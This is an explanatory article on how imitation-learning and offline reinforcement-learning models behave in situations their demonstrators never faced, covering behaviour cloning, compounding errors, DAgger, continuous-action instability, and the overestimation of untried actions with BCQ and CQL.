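# How imitation models treat situations their demonstrators never faced

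## What an imitation model is and what counts as a new situation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of a demonstrator acting. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be an older control program. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games, and a language model that learns to continue human text does much the same thing with words. The method is useful because, as Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), it is often simple to demonstrate a behaviour and hard to write down a reward that would produce it. For example, very few of the people who can show how to merge onto a motorway could write a reward for it.

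Any record of a demonstrator's behavior is finite, so an imitation model will eventually encounter a situation the demonstrator never faced. It still has to act, and it may become cautious or do things the demonstrator would never have done.

### Learning to predict the demonstrator

A policy is a rule π that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. The imitator is a learned policy that chooses actions in place of the demonstrator.

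Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to build an imitation model, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to pairs of situations and demonstrated actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. Foster and colleagues do not make this assumption, and their version is more useful here because a model that imitates a reckless driver should predict reckless driving.

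The usual training objective is the log loss. For N recorded pairs it is

loss(π) = −(1/N) × [log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_N | s_N)]

With natural logarithms, the loss for a pair is 0.11 if the imitator gave probability 0.9 to the action the demonstrator took, and 4.6 if it gave that action probability 0.01. Training adjusts the policy to minimize the average loss across pairs.

Maximising the log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, averaged over the demonstrations, as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes. KL divergence measures how far the demonstrator's probability distribution over actions, p, departs from the imitator's, q. It is the sum of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions a. Suppose that at some junction the demonstrator stops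 with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1, while the imitator gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The two objectives are equivalent because the part of the formula that depends only on the demonstrator stays fixed while the imitator changes.

The KL divergence objective penalises an imitator very heavily for leaving out something the demonstrator does, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something the demonstrator never does. For example, if the demonstrator always stops at a red light and the imitator gives stopping a probability of 0.99 and driving through 0.01, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. If the demonstrator does something once in a hundred times and the imitator gives it probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

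A bigger gap arises because the loss adds up only recorded pairs. A driving model might learn from 20,000 junction crossings, all with working traffic lights, and then reach a junction where a power failure has left the light dead. No term in the loss depended on what the policy does there. One imitator could put 0.99 on stopping and another 0.99 on driving straight through, and both could have exactly the same training loss. Each still produces probabilities for its actions, because they have to add up to one, but these are a by-product of how the network happens to extend what it learned from working lights.

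### Three ways to meet something new

The world itself can produce new situations, such as the dead light, new objects, rare events and new robot bodies. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup is not enough to establish how to grip it.

An imitator can also create new situations through its own errors. If the car drifts forty centimetres towards the kerb, its camera records a view that a careful driver never recorded. The model's predictions are worse there, so the car may drift further. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat this build-up of small errors as one of the main obstacles to trusting a cloned policy.

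An action can also be new in a familiar situation. For example, the recordings might contain thousands of scenes with a green light at an ordinary junction, but none in which the driver swerves into the oncoming lane to pass a queue. An imitation model acting alone will seldom do this. The gap in the data starts to matter when another program searches the possible actions for the one that scores best, because it then relies on an estimate that no recording supports.

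The distinction between these cases matters because a remedy for one can be useless for another. More footage of careful driving does little to correct drift, because careful drivers don't drift. A detector for strange camera images might catch the dead light, but it won't help when the image is normal and only the action is odd.

### Why nearly every input is new

The support of the training data is the set of situations, or of situation and action pairs, that the data cover. For a short list of discrete situations, the support is easy to determine, because the recordings either contain a dead light or they don't. But a situation missing from the recordings can still occur. If one crossing in 100,000 has a dead light, a record of 20,000 crossings will contain none about 82% of the time.

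People call an input out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it is unlikely or impossible under the distribution that produced the training data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, say that the term has no generally agreed precise definition. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to whole datasets, calling test data OOD when their joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs from that of the training data. The survey distinguishes a change in the inputs alone (covariate shift) from a change in how inputs relate to outputs. New roads with the same driving habits would be covariate shift. A move from San Francisco to London changes the relation as well, because a driver on an empty two-way street should now keep left instead of right.

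Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a definition of "covered" that requires an exact match in the training data is of no use for them. A looser definition also fails, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) explain in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. It counts an input as covered if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a 1988 theorem shows that about 2^(d/2)/d samples are needed before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. That result holds in the limit of large d, but as a rough guide it gives about 11 trillion samples at d = 100, and an image in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, has 150,528 dimensions.

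In high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds more than 99% of the volume. A new point therefore almost always lands near the edge, outside the region that earlier points enclose.

The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to turn each ImageNet photo into 512 numbers, then kept a random few of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of test photos fell inside the hull of the training photos. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Yet networks classify such photos well, so being outside the hull is no sign that a model will fail. Almost everything a driving model sees on an ordinary day is new in some respect.

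It matters which features of an input are new, as well as how new the input is. A dead traffic light differs from a lit one by only a small patch of pixels but should change the driving, while dusk changes the whole picture and should not. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) defines a novelty detector's task as scoring an input on its core features and ignoring its style. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes by whether they alter what the robot sees, what it should do, or both.

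Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, turn that idea into a test against a particular dataset. A task is in-distribution if some demonstration looks like it and contains the right actions. It requires visual generalisation if the right actions are in the data but only in scenes that look different, and behavioural generalisation if no demonstration contains the right actions. Their software retrieves the most relevant demonstrations and uses a vision-language model to compare them with the task. On one family of tasks it classified 92.5% of cases correctly, though it did worse where the visual differences were subtle.

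By this test, how new a dead traffic light is depends on what else the recordings contain. Suppose the right response is to treat the junction as a four-way stop. If the recordings include four-way stops with signs, they already contain the needed actions, and only the look of the junction is new. If they don't, the behaviour is new as well.

### Not knowing, and merely varying

Suppose the recordings hold 1,000 approaches to an amber light from thirty metres, and the demonstrator braked in 500 and carried on in 500. A good imitator predicts a 0.5 probability of braking, with a standard error of about 0.016. Another million recordings would make that estimate more precise, but the imitator still couldn't tell whether the demonstrator would brake on a given approach, because the demonstrator's own choices vary by chance.

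If we set the amber cases aside, the recordings show only red lights, where the demonstrator always stopped, and green lights, where the demonstrator always went. Two simple rules fit every recording: "stop unless the light is green" and "go unless the light is red". At a dead light, the first rule means stopping and the second means going. Someone who finds the rules equally plausible would again predict a 0.5 probability of stopping, but a single recording of this demonstrator at a dead light would settle which rule fits. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge and that more data or a better model could remove.

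Both cases give a probability of 0.5, so the final probability alone cannot distinguish them. A Bayesian model can, because it keeps many candidate policies, weights each by how plausible it is given the data, and averages their predictions. *Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation* (Pignat and Calinon, 2019) compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian imitators on a simple two-dimensional movement task. The Bayesian imitator had low uncertainty only near the demonstrations. The non-Bayesian imitator's uncertainty reflected only the variation among the demonstrated movements, so it did not indicate when the imitator was far from them.

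Full Bayesian averaging requires a lot of computation for large networks, so engineers often train an ensemble of several models for the same task instead and use the models' disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

An imitator that can estimate its own uncertainty still needs a way to choose an action. In one version of the model that Pignat and Calinon describe, the distribution over commands far from the data reverts to the prior, meaning whatever the designers assumed before any demonstrations. Whether that is safe depends on the prior. They propose blending the imitator with a separate controller that takes over where the imitator's uncertainty is high. They also warn against simply averaging demonstrations, because if some pass above an obstacle and others below it, the average command goes straight at the obstacle.

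### Permissive and cautious

An imitator is permissive if, in a new situation, it gives usable probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. It is cautious if it withholds action, falls back on a safe default or asks for help. The same model can be both, because the first definition concerns the probabilities it assigns and the second concerns what it does.

At the dead traffic light, an imitator might assign a probability of 0.90 to stopping, 0.09 to creeping forward and 0.01 to driving through at full speed, which this demonstrator would never do.

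- What does it predict? Mostly the right thing. Its top answer is to stop, and a test of prediction accuracy would find little wrong.
- What does it do when a program samples actions from it? About one crossing in a hundred goes at full speed. Over a hundred dead lights, the chance of at least one such crossing is 63%. A program that always took the most probable action would have none.
- What can an optimiser draw out of it? Let a program sample 500 candidate actions and keep the one that gets the car across soonest. It will find the full-speed crossing more than 99% of the time.

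The third answer is the worrying one, and it is easy to miss. Gammelli and colleagues describe a similar problem in robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Optimisation naturally favours plans that the model's errors make look better than they are.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. An imitator might spread its probability evenly over ten actions, nine of them bad, while controlling a car that pulls over whenever the spread is too wide. The car behaves cautiously even though the imitator's predictions are permissive. An optimiser that uses only the probabilities, without the pull-over rule, could still choose any of the nine bad actions.

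Caution can cause problems, as it did in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company designed its robotaxis to treat dark signals as four-way stops, though they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Because this rule was designed, the outage wasn't a test of imitation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests piled up, and some of the delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. Such cars are normally designed to stop when unsure, according to Fortune (2025), which interviewed the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman about the outage. When hundreds of cars stop at once, they cause a traffic problem rather than just a nuisance.

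### When the demonstrator has no answer

All of this assumes that there is something the demonstrator would do at a dead traffic light. Foster and colleagues make this true by definition, because their expert policy is a function with a value in every situation. People don't have such a function. A driver who has never met a dead light may not know what she would do, and might do different things on different days.

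The rules don't always help either when traffic lights stop working. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to stop as if there were stop signs in all directions. Britain's *The Official Highway Code* tells them to treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care. Hong Kong has no law for this situation, only accepted practice, according to CLIC's *What should drivers and pedestrians do*. An imitator that learned from drivers in all three places has no single right answer to learn, however much data it has.

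Sometimes the ordinary rule is clear but a person overrides it. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a November 2026 recall partly concerned junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. To an imitation model trained on recordings without such officers, the road and the signal would look familiar, but the officer's gestures would reverse what the driver should do.

Even when there is no answer to what a demonstrator would do in a new situation, it is often fairly clear what the demonstrator would never do. Drivers in California, Britain and Hong Kong may disagree about who goes first at a dead traffic light, but none of their guidance allows a driver to cross at full speed without looking. An imitator's action can therefore be wrong even if nobody can say what the demonstrator would have done.

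## Small errors lead to states nobody demonstrated (1989 onward)

In 1989 a small neural network called ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through the woods at Carnegie Mellon University, at about half a metre per second. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls this line of research the seminal work in imitation learning, although the first version of ALVINN did not learn from a person. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The images showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training data included off-centre views.

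Pomerleau hoped that later versions would learn by watching someone drive. He foresaw that they would also need examples of getting back to the middle of the road, which careful driving does not provide.

The next version learned from a person, in about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how software created the examples of recovery that the driver had not demonstrated. The program shifted each camera image sideways to create 14 more, seven to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres. The van therefore seemed to be up to 1.75 metres to either side of its true position. The program moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective correct.

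Each shifted image also needed a new steering direction. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau assumed that the correct direction would bring the van to the point the person had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. Suppose that distance is 20 metres, the driver was going straight, and the shifted image puts the van one metre too far right. The new steering direction is then a gentle left turn with a radius of about 200 metres. With this training, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

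The driver never demonstrated these recoveries. Pomerleau derived them from his knowledge of geometry and steering, and they worked because he knew which error to expect and how to correct it. He had no such remedy ready for other surprises, and in two such situations the networks steered neither cautiously nor as a human driver would. One network learned on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. The network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, and shifting the images didn't help because the ditch was on the right in all of them. At a fork, the 1989 network could produce two very different steering directions, one for each branch, and it often swung between them.

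### How one mistake can cost the whole run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage drift can do. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the imitator's error rate in the demonstrator's situations, meaning the chance that it picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

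cost of imitator ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the imitator does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it stays in the kind of situation the demonstrator faced. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most the imitator's error rate at that step in the demonstrator's situations. After the mistake, the recordings place no limit on what happens, so every remaining step could incur the maximum penalty of 1, for a total of at most T. Adding the error rates over all T steps gives Tε, and multiplying by the maximum total penalty, T, gives T²ε.

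For example, take ε = 0.01 and T = 100, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance of getting through the run without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If every step from the first mistake on costs 1, the expected cost at step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and these add up to about 37 over the run. A program that sorted 100 unrelated photos with the same error rate would make one mistake on average. (The bound itself gives 100, because it charges for T steps even when the mistake comes near the end.)

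The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. With ε = 0.001, the expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the cost.

In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow this way. Ross and colleagues give an example from sequence prediction, where the learner trains with the correct previous symbol as input but must use its own previous guess after training. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a simple case where one mistake makes every later guess wrong until another mistake flips the guesses back. Even with these accidental corrections, an error rate of 0.01 leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

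The bound is a worst case, though, and doesn't predict what the imitator will actually do. The proof assumes the worst possible performance after the first mistake because the recordings don't rule it out. The same bound is consistent with a car that drifts forty centimetres and steers back, one that drifts and stops at the kerb, and one that drives into a lake.

### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

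One solution is to collect data in the places where the imitator actually goes. The method of Ross and colleagues, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and an imitator trains on the recordings.
2. The imitator takes control and performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For each situation the imitator reached, the demonstrator gives the action they would have chosen. The program records these answers but does not carry them out.
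4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end, the designers keep the imitator that does best in a validation test.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions. This stops a poor first imitator from filling the training data with situations a better one would never reach.

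DAgger's better guarantee depends on whether the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes. Suppose that when the imitator takes one wrong action and the demonstrator controls the rest of the run, that action adds at most u to the total cost. Replacing the demonstrator with the imitator one step at a time then adds at most uε per step, where ε is the imitator's chance of a wrong action. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most uTε. DAgger achieves this bound up to a constant, given enough rounds.

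If a mistake takes three steps to correct, u is 3, and the extra cost in the example above is at most 3 instead of 100. u is similarly small for a car that drifts a little on a wide road. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin every remaining step, so u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than before. The comparison is also imperfect because ε in DAgger's bound is the error rate in the imitator's own situations, which may be harder than the demonstrator's.

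Bagnell reports that in a racing video game, plain supervised learning averaged three to four failures per lap, while DAgger quickly got close to zero with the same number of examples from the teacher. Adding more ordinary recordings never closed the gap. DAgger also trained a small drone to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. The drone's remaining crashes happened because it had no memory, which correcting its drift could not provide. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

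DAgger needs an imitator that can safely make mistakes and a demonstrator who remains available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that DAgger's theory assumes an environment that restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. A salesperson who offends a client cannot restart the relationship. Later variants reduce the demonstrator's work by consulting them only when the imitator seems likely to err.

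### When longer runs cost nothing extra

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid the penalty for long runs without asking the demonstrator anything. The log loss is important to this result. Added up over a whole run, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gives to the demonstrator's entire sequence of actions. In the example above, that probability is 0.37 and the loss is about 1. An imitator with a much lower total loss would probably reproduce the whole run without departing from the demonstrator.

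Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and the recordings contain n complete runs. The chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's actions anywhere in a new run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whatever the run's length. The extra cost is at most this chance multiplied by R, the largest total cost a run can have. If only the car's arrival matters, R is 1 and this limit does not depend on the length of the journey. If each step can cost 1, R equals the number of steps, T, and the limit grows in proportion to T instead of T².

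This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which holds the error rate per step, ε, fixed as the run length T grows. With a fixed number of recorded runs, longer runs contain more examples, so ε can fall as T grows. This requires that the same rule apply throughout the run and that the imitator be able to learn the demonstrator's rule. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the gap between imitator and demonstrator did not grow with longer runs, and in Atari games it shrank slightly.

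The log loss achieves this by making departures from the demonstrator rare. If one run in a thousand departs, the bound still counts the full R as lost on that run, because the recordings still contain just as little information about it.

### Steering angles are harder than button presses

The log-loss argument applies only if the imitator usually reproduces the demonstrator's actions exactly. That is possible with words or button presses, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. If the demonstrator steers 2.30 degrees and the imitator steers 2.31, the error is tiny but the actions do not match. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can come within about 1/n of a smooth function after n perfect examples and still have an exact-match error rate of 100%.

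Tiny misses would seem harmless in a stable system, where the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that stability isn't enough. Their theorem covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add the same amount of randomness everywhere, if they add any. Some systems are stable both with the demonstrator in control and with nobody acting, yet such an imitator's cost grows at least in proportion to

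1.05^H × (error on the demonstrations)

where H is the number of steps. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. No cleverer way of learning from the recordings avoids the problem as long as it produces an imitator of this kind. That includes offline reinforcement learning, which learns to maximise reward from a fixed record of past behaviour.

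The proof uses two systems, A and B, that look identical in the recordings. Near the target, the demonstrator's path never has any sideways error, so the recordings do not show how the demonstrator would correct one. A smooth imitator answers a small sideways error x with a correction of roughly a × x, but the recordings do not determine the number a. With one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies the error as follows:

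| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Any correction a | 1.4 + a | a − 0.9 |
| A's demonstrator (a = −1.4) | 0 | −2.3 |
| B's demonstrator (a = 0.9) | 2.3 | 0 |
| Best compromise (a = −0.25) | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Each demonstrator's correction removes the error in one step in its own system but would more than double it in the other. To shrink the error, the correction has to lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in B. These ranges don't overlap, so even with the best compromise the error grows by 15% a step, and after 50 steps it is more than a thousand times its original size. The original error can be very small, and it arises because, elsewhere in the state space, the demonstrator follows a curved rule that the imitator can only approximate.

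Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In B, a sideways error shrinks by a tenth at each step. In A, the error would grow by itself, but an interaction between the system's two state variables keeps it under control. The demonstrated actions cancel that interaction, so an imitator that copies them in A cancels it too, without having learned the correction the demonstrator would use instead. A designer who knew which system the imitator was in could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep that system stable.

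This case is harder than the dead traffic light, where two rules also fitted every recording. At the light, an imitator that can't tell which rule is right can at least stop. Here the safe default conflicts with the demonstrations, and an imitator that took it would score badly on the test its designers use to judge it.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the difficult system. As training went on, the imitator made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations but controlled the system less well. Random control inputs did better over time than every learned policy, because the system damped their effects. A falling validation loss is therefore not enough to show that an imitator is safe to run. The simulated system was built to be hard, so these results don't mean that most robots would do better with random inputs.

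Some common robotics methods did better in the same simulation. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This avoided the exponential growth in error because the imitator cannot react wrongly to its own error during a chunk, which gives the system's natural stability time to reduce it. Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, also beat plain behaviour cloning, but the test used no camera images, so it did not show how the method responds to unfamiliar ones.

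Chunking relies on a system that is stable without control. For systems that are not, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid exponential growth in error, however complicated its policy. In the worst case, the error grows by a factor of 2^H over H steps, up to a ceiling.

Better data can help even in cases where changing the algorithm can't. If the demonstrator's states are spread out enough, and the demonstrator reliably brings the system back under control, plain behaviour cloning works and the penalty grows only in proportion to H. Small random disturbances can create this spread by pushing the demonstrator off the usual path. The recordings then include sideways errors and their corrections, which are needed to tell A from B. Pomerleau's shifted images had supplied the same kind of information artificially.

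### What wider coverage did in a driving simulator

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, describes a deliberate attempt to widen the range of situations in the training data, using the driving simulator CARLA. By Kieto's account, an early model trained on roughly seven minutes of manual driving could already follow the road in one simulated town. About one run in ten still ended in a collision, and failures were concentrated in situations with little training data.

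Kieto later replaced the manual recordings with ones collected by a program, which went through the starting points on two town maps and worked out which turns were possible at the next junction. The simulator's autopilot then drove from each point for 30 seconds, and the program kept a recording only after checking which turn the autopilot had made. The final imitator trained on 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving. It drove for hours without a collision on both training routes and new ones, and it could also drive in a town it had never seen.

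Sometimes the car left its lane or the road, steered back and carried on. None of the recordings showed a recovery from a deviation that large. However, the program had started each recording with the car up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees out of line, so the autopilot had made many small corrections. Kieto suggests that the imitator extended these to larger errors. That would fit the theory about spread-out data, but nobody has tested it.

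This is weak evidence about coverage in particular, because the amount of data also grew nearly thirtyfold between the early and the final imitator, and an autopilot replaced the human driver. The roads were empty, and Kieto watched the drives without logging scores. The imitator also received a list of points along the lane, calculated from the car's true position, so its input showed where the road was even after the car had left it. A car with only a camera would have a harder time.

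Even so, the recoveries show how little the worst-case bounds predict. At 20 decisions a second, an hour of driving is 72,000 steps. The total cost can never exceed the number of steps, T, so the quadratic bound is informative only if the error rate is below one in 72,000. At any higher rate, the bound allows both a crash in the first minute and a perfect hour. Which happens depends on how the network generalizes to views outside the recordings, and that has to be determined by experiment.

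### Imitators that cannot match their demonstrator

Some errors remain however much data there is. A robot may have a slower arm than its demonstrator or lack information the demonstrator had. The robot then drifts because it cannot follow the demonstrated path, and not only because of small mistakes.

Suppose a waiter carries trays through a swinging door. Nine times out of ten he slips through before it swings back, and otherwise he gives up and puts the tray down. A robot learns from him but can't move as fast. It could prop the door open and go through slowly, which the waiter never does, or it could put the tray down as he does.

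To match the waiter as often as possible, the robot should put the tray down every time. That matches him one time in ten, while propping the door open never does. Minimising the KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the waiter's leads to the same choice, because the divergence is log 10 (about 2.3 nats) if the robot always puts the tray down and infinite if it ever props the door. Behaviour cloning instead minimises the divergence from demonstrator to imitator. Measured on what happens at the door, that divergence is always infinite, because the robot can never produce the quick pass. So the objective can't rank the imperfect imitations, and the outcome depends on how the training method approximates a target it can't reach.

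A robot cloned from a waiter's recordings might send its motors the commands for his quick pass through a door, but its arm would lag behind and the door would close on the tray. The waiter has never been in that position, so his recordings don't show how to get out of it, and a thousand more wouldn't either. A robot like this will keep failing in ways its demonstrator never did.

Imitation appeals to people who worry about safety because it seems to guarantee that a machine will never do anything its demonstrator wouldn't do. The robot at the door comes with no such guarantee, and its owner wouldn't want one, because the best thing the robot could do is prop the door open, which the waiter never does.

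DAgger can help here if the robot can carry out the waiter's advice about a jammed tray. If he advises pulling back faster than the arm can move, even the best available policy will have a high error rate, and DAgger's bound will stay high too. Bagnell makes the related point that collecting images of every possible road may not work, because the learner may not be able to represent a policy that handles them all.

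*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners of this kind. It uses interactive methods, which run the policy during training so that it practises in the situations its own actions lead to. It also uses a set of continuous control tasks to test which states the practice runs should start from.

Another option is to score the robot on the result, such as whether the tray arrives, instead of training it to match the waiter's actions. The robot could then discover that propping the door open works. But because it would be choosing actions for their score, it could just as well discover a method that works but that the waiter would never allow.

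## Offline reinforcement learning overrates actions nobody tried (2018 onward)

A program that chooses actions by their scores has to estimate the score of each action, even those that no recording contains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* how inaccurate those estimates can be. They trained pairs of learning programs, called agents, to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. Both agents in a pair used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but the first collected the data by trying actions, while the second learned only from the first agent's recordings. The second agent did much worse in every trial, although its algorithm should have been able to learn from any agent's experience.

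### How a guess becomes a target

The algorithm estimates a value function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s (the situation it is in) and follows its policy from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, often 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

An agent can learn Q from single steps. Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. In Q-learning, the Bellman update moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

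r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state.

Suppose a recording shows a car braking as it approaches a junction, then waiting at the line. To value the braking, the update uses the highest estimated value among the actions the car could take from the line. The recorded driver always waited for a gap, so the data support the estimate for waiting. But the maximum also covers pulling out in front of a lorry, which no recording contains. The network still produces an estimate for that action, and if it is the highest, it goes into the target for braking and later into the target for whatever the car did before braking.

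Fujimoto and colleagues call errors in the estimated values of untried actions extrapolation error. These estimates can be too high or too low, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favors the ones that are too high. An agent that can act in the world soon corrects them by trying the overrated actions and observing the results, but an agent learning from a fixed record can't.

### Eight untried actions

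Suppose the data show that the best recorded action in some state is worth exactly 1. Eight untried actions are each worth 0, and the network's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the eight averages about 1.42. It exceeds 1 about 75% of the time, and the agent then takes an untried action and gets no reward. On average, the agent estimates a reward of about 1.50 for the action it chooses but receives 0.25. With a hundred untried actions, the agent would almost never choose the recorded action.

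The Bellman update then passes the error back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the same overstatement of 0.5 occurred at every later state, the estimate would be too high by 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50.

The hopping experiments showed this kind of runaway growth. Besides the paired agents, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on two other records of a million steps each, with five runs per record. The first record came from an agent that had added a lot of random noise to its actions, so that the record would cover many states and actions. The new agent's value estimates were still unstable, and it did worse than the agent that had produced the record. The second record came from a trained expert. Behaviour cloning does well with such data, but the reinforcement learner soon began taking actions the expert would not take. Its value estimates shot up, and it failed to learn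 the task.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the errors on a similar hopping task. A common precaution is to train several Q networks and use the lowest of their estimates. On one dataset, the estimates were still too high by 3.71 million with two networks and by about 24,000 with twenty. Fujimoto and colleagues had also tried ensembles, training a policy to choose the actions on which four or ten networks agreed most. This steadied the values but did not keep the agent to the expert's actions.

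### Staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' own solution limits the maximum to actions like those in the record. In its simplest form, for problems with a short list of states and actions, the target becomes

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), over only those a′ that the record contains in state s′

If the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the record consists of complete runs, the policy this produces does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded state. It can do better by joining the good start of one run to the good finish of another.

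Exact matches are no use when states and actions vary continuously. The practical version, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), therefore trains an imitation model G on the record and lets it propose the actions:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξᵢ with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξᵢ)

Here a₁ to a_n are samples from G in state s, with n = 10 in the experiments. Each ξᵢ is a small adjustment, between −Φ and Φ, from another network trained to raise Q. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is close to behaviour cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning and again overrates actions nobody tried.

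BCQ was the only method in the tests that matched or beat the recorded behaviour on every task, although cloning did best when the data came from an expert. When the data came from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise, BCQ did much better than the demonstrator, while cloning did poorly. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar pattern in Atari games, where earlier algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data and a version of BCQ beat them all.

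This method depends on the imitator, G, giving very little probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. If G gives such an action a probability of 0.01, a set of ten samples will include it about 10% of the time, and the recorded data has no examples from which Q could learn to give it a low value.

### Lowering the estimates

Kumar and colleagues changed the estimates and left the choice of actions free. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) trains Q on the loss

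α × [average Q over the learned policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The last term is the ordinary Bellman update. The bracket lowers the estimates for actions the learned policy favours and raises them for recorded actions. Where the two sets coincide, the effects cancel. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. (In the version that Kumar and colleagues mostly tested, the first average is log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth stand-in for the highest Q.)

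The effect is easiest to see if the program stores a separate number for each state and action. Each update then sets

Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)

where π is the learned policy and β is the recorded one. Suppose the recorded driver waited at the line 90% of the time and pulled out 10% of the time, while the learned policy would pull out 90% of the time. The estimate for pulling out falls by 8α, and the estimate for waiting rises by about 0.9α.

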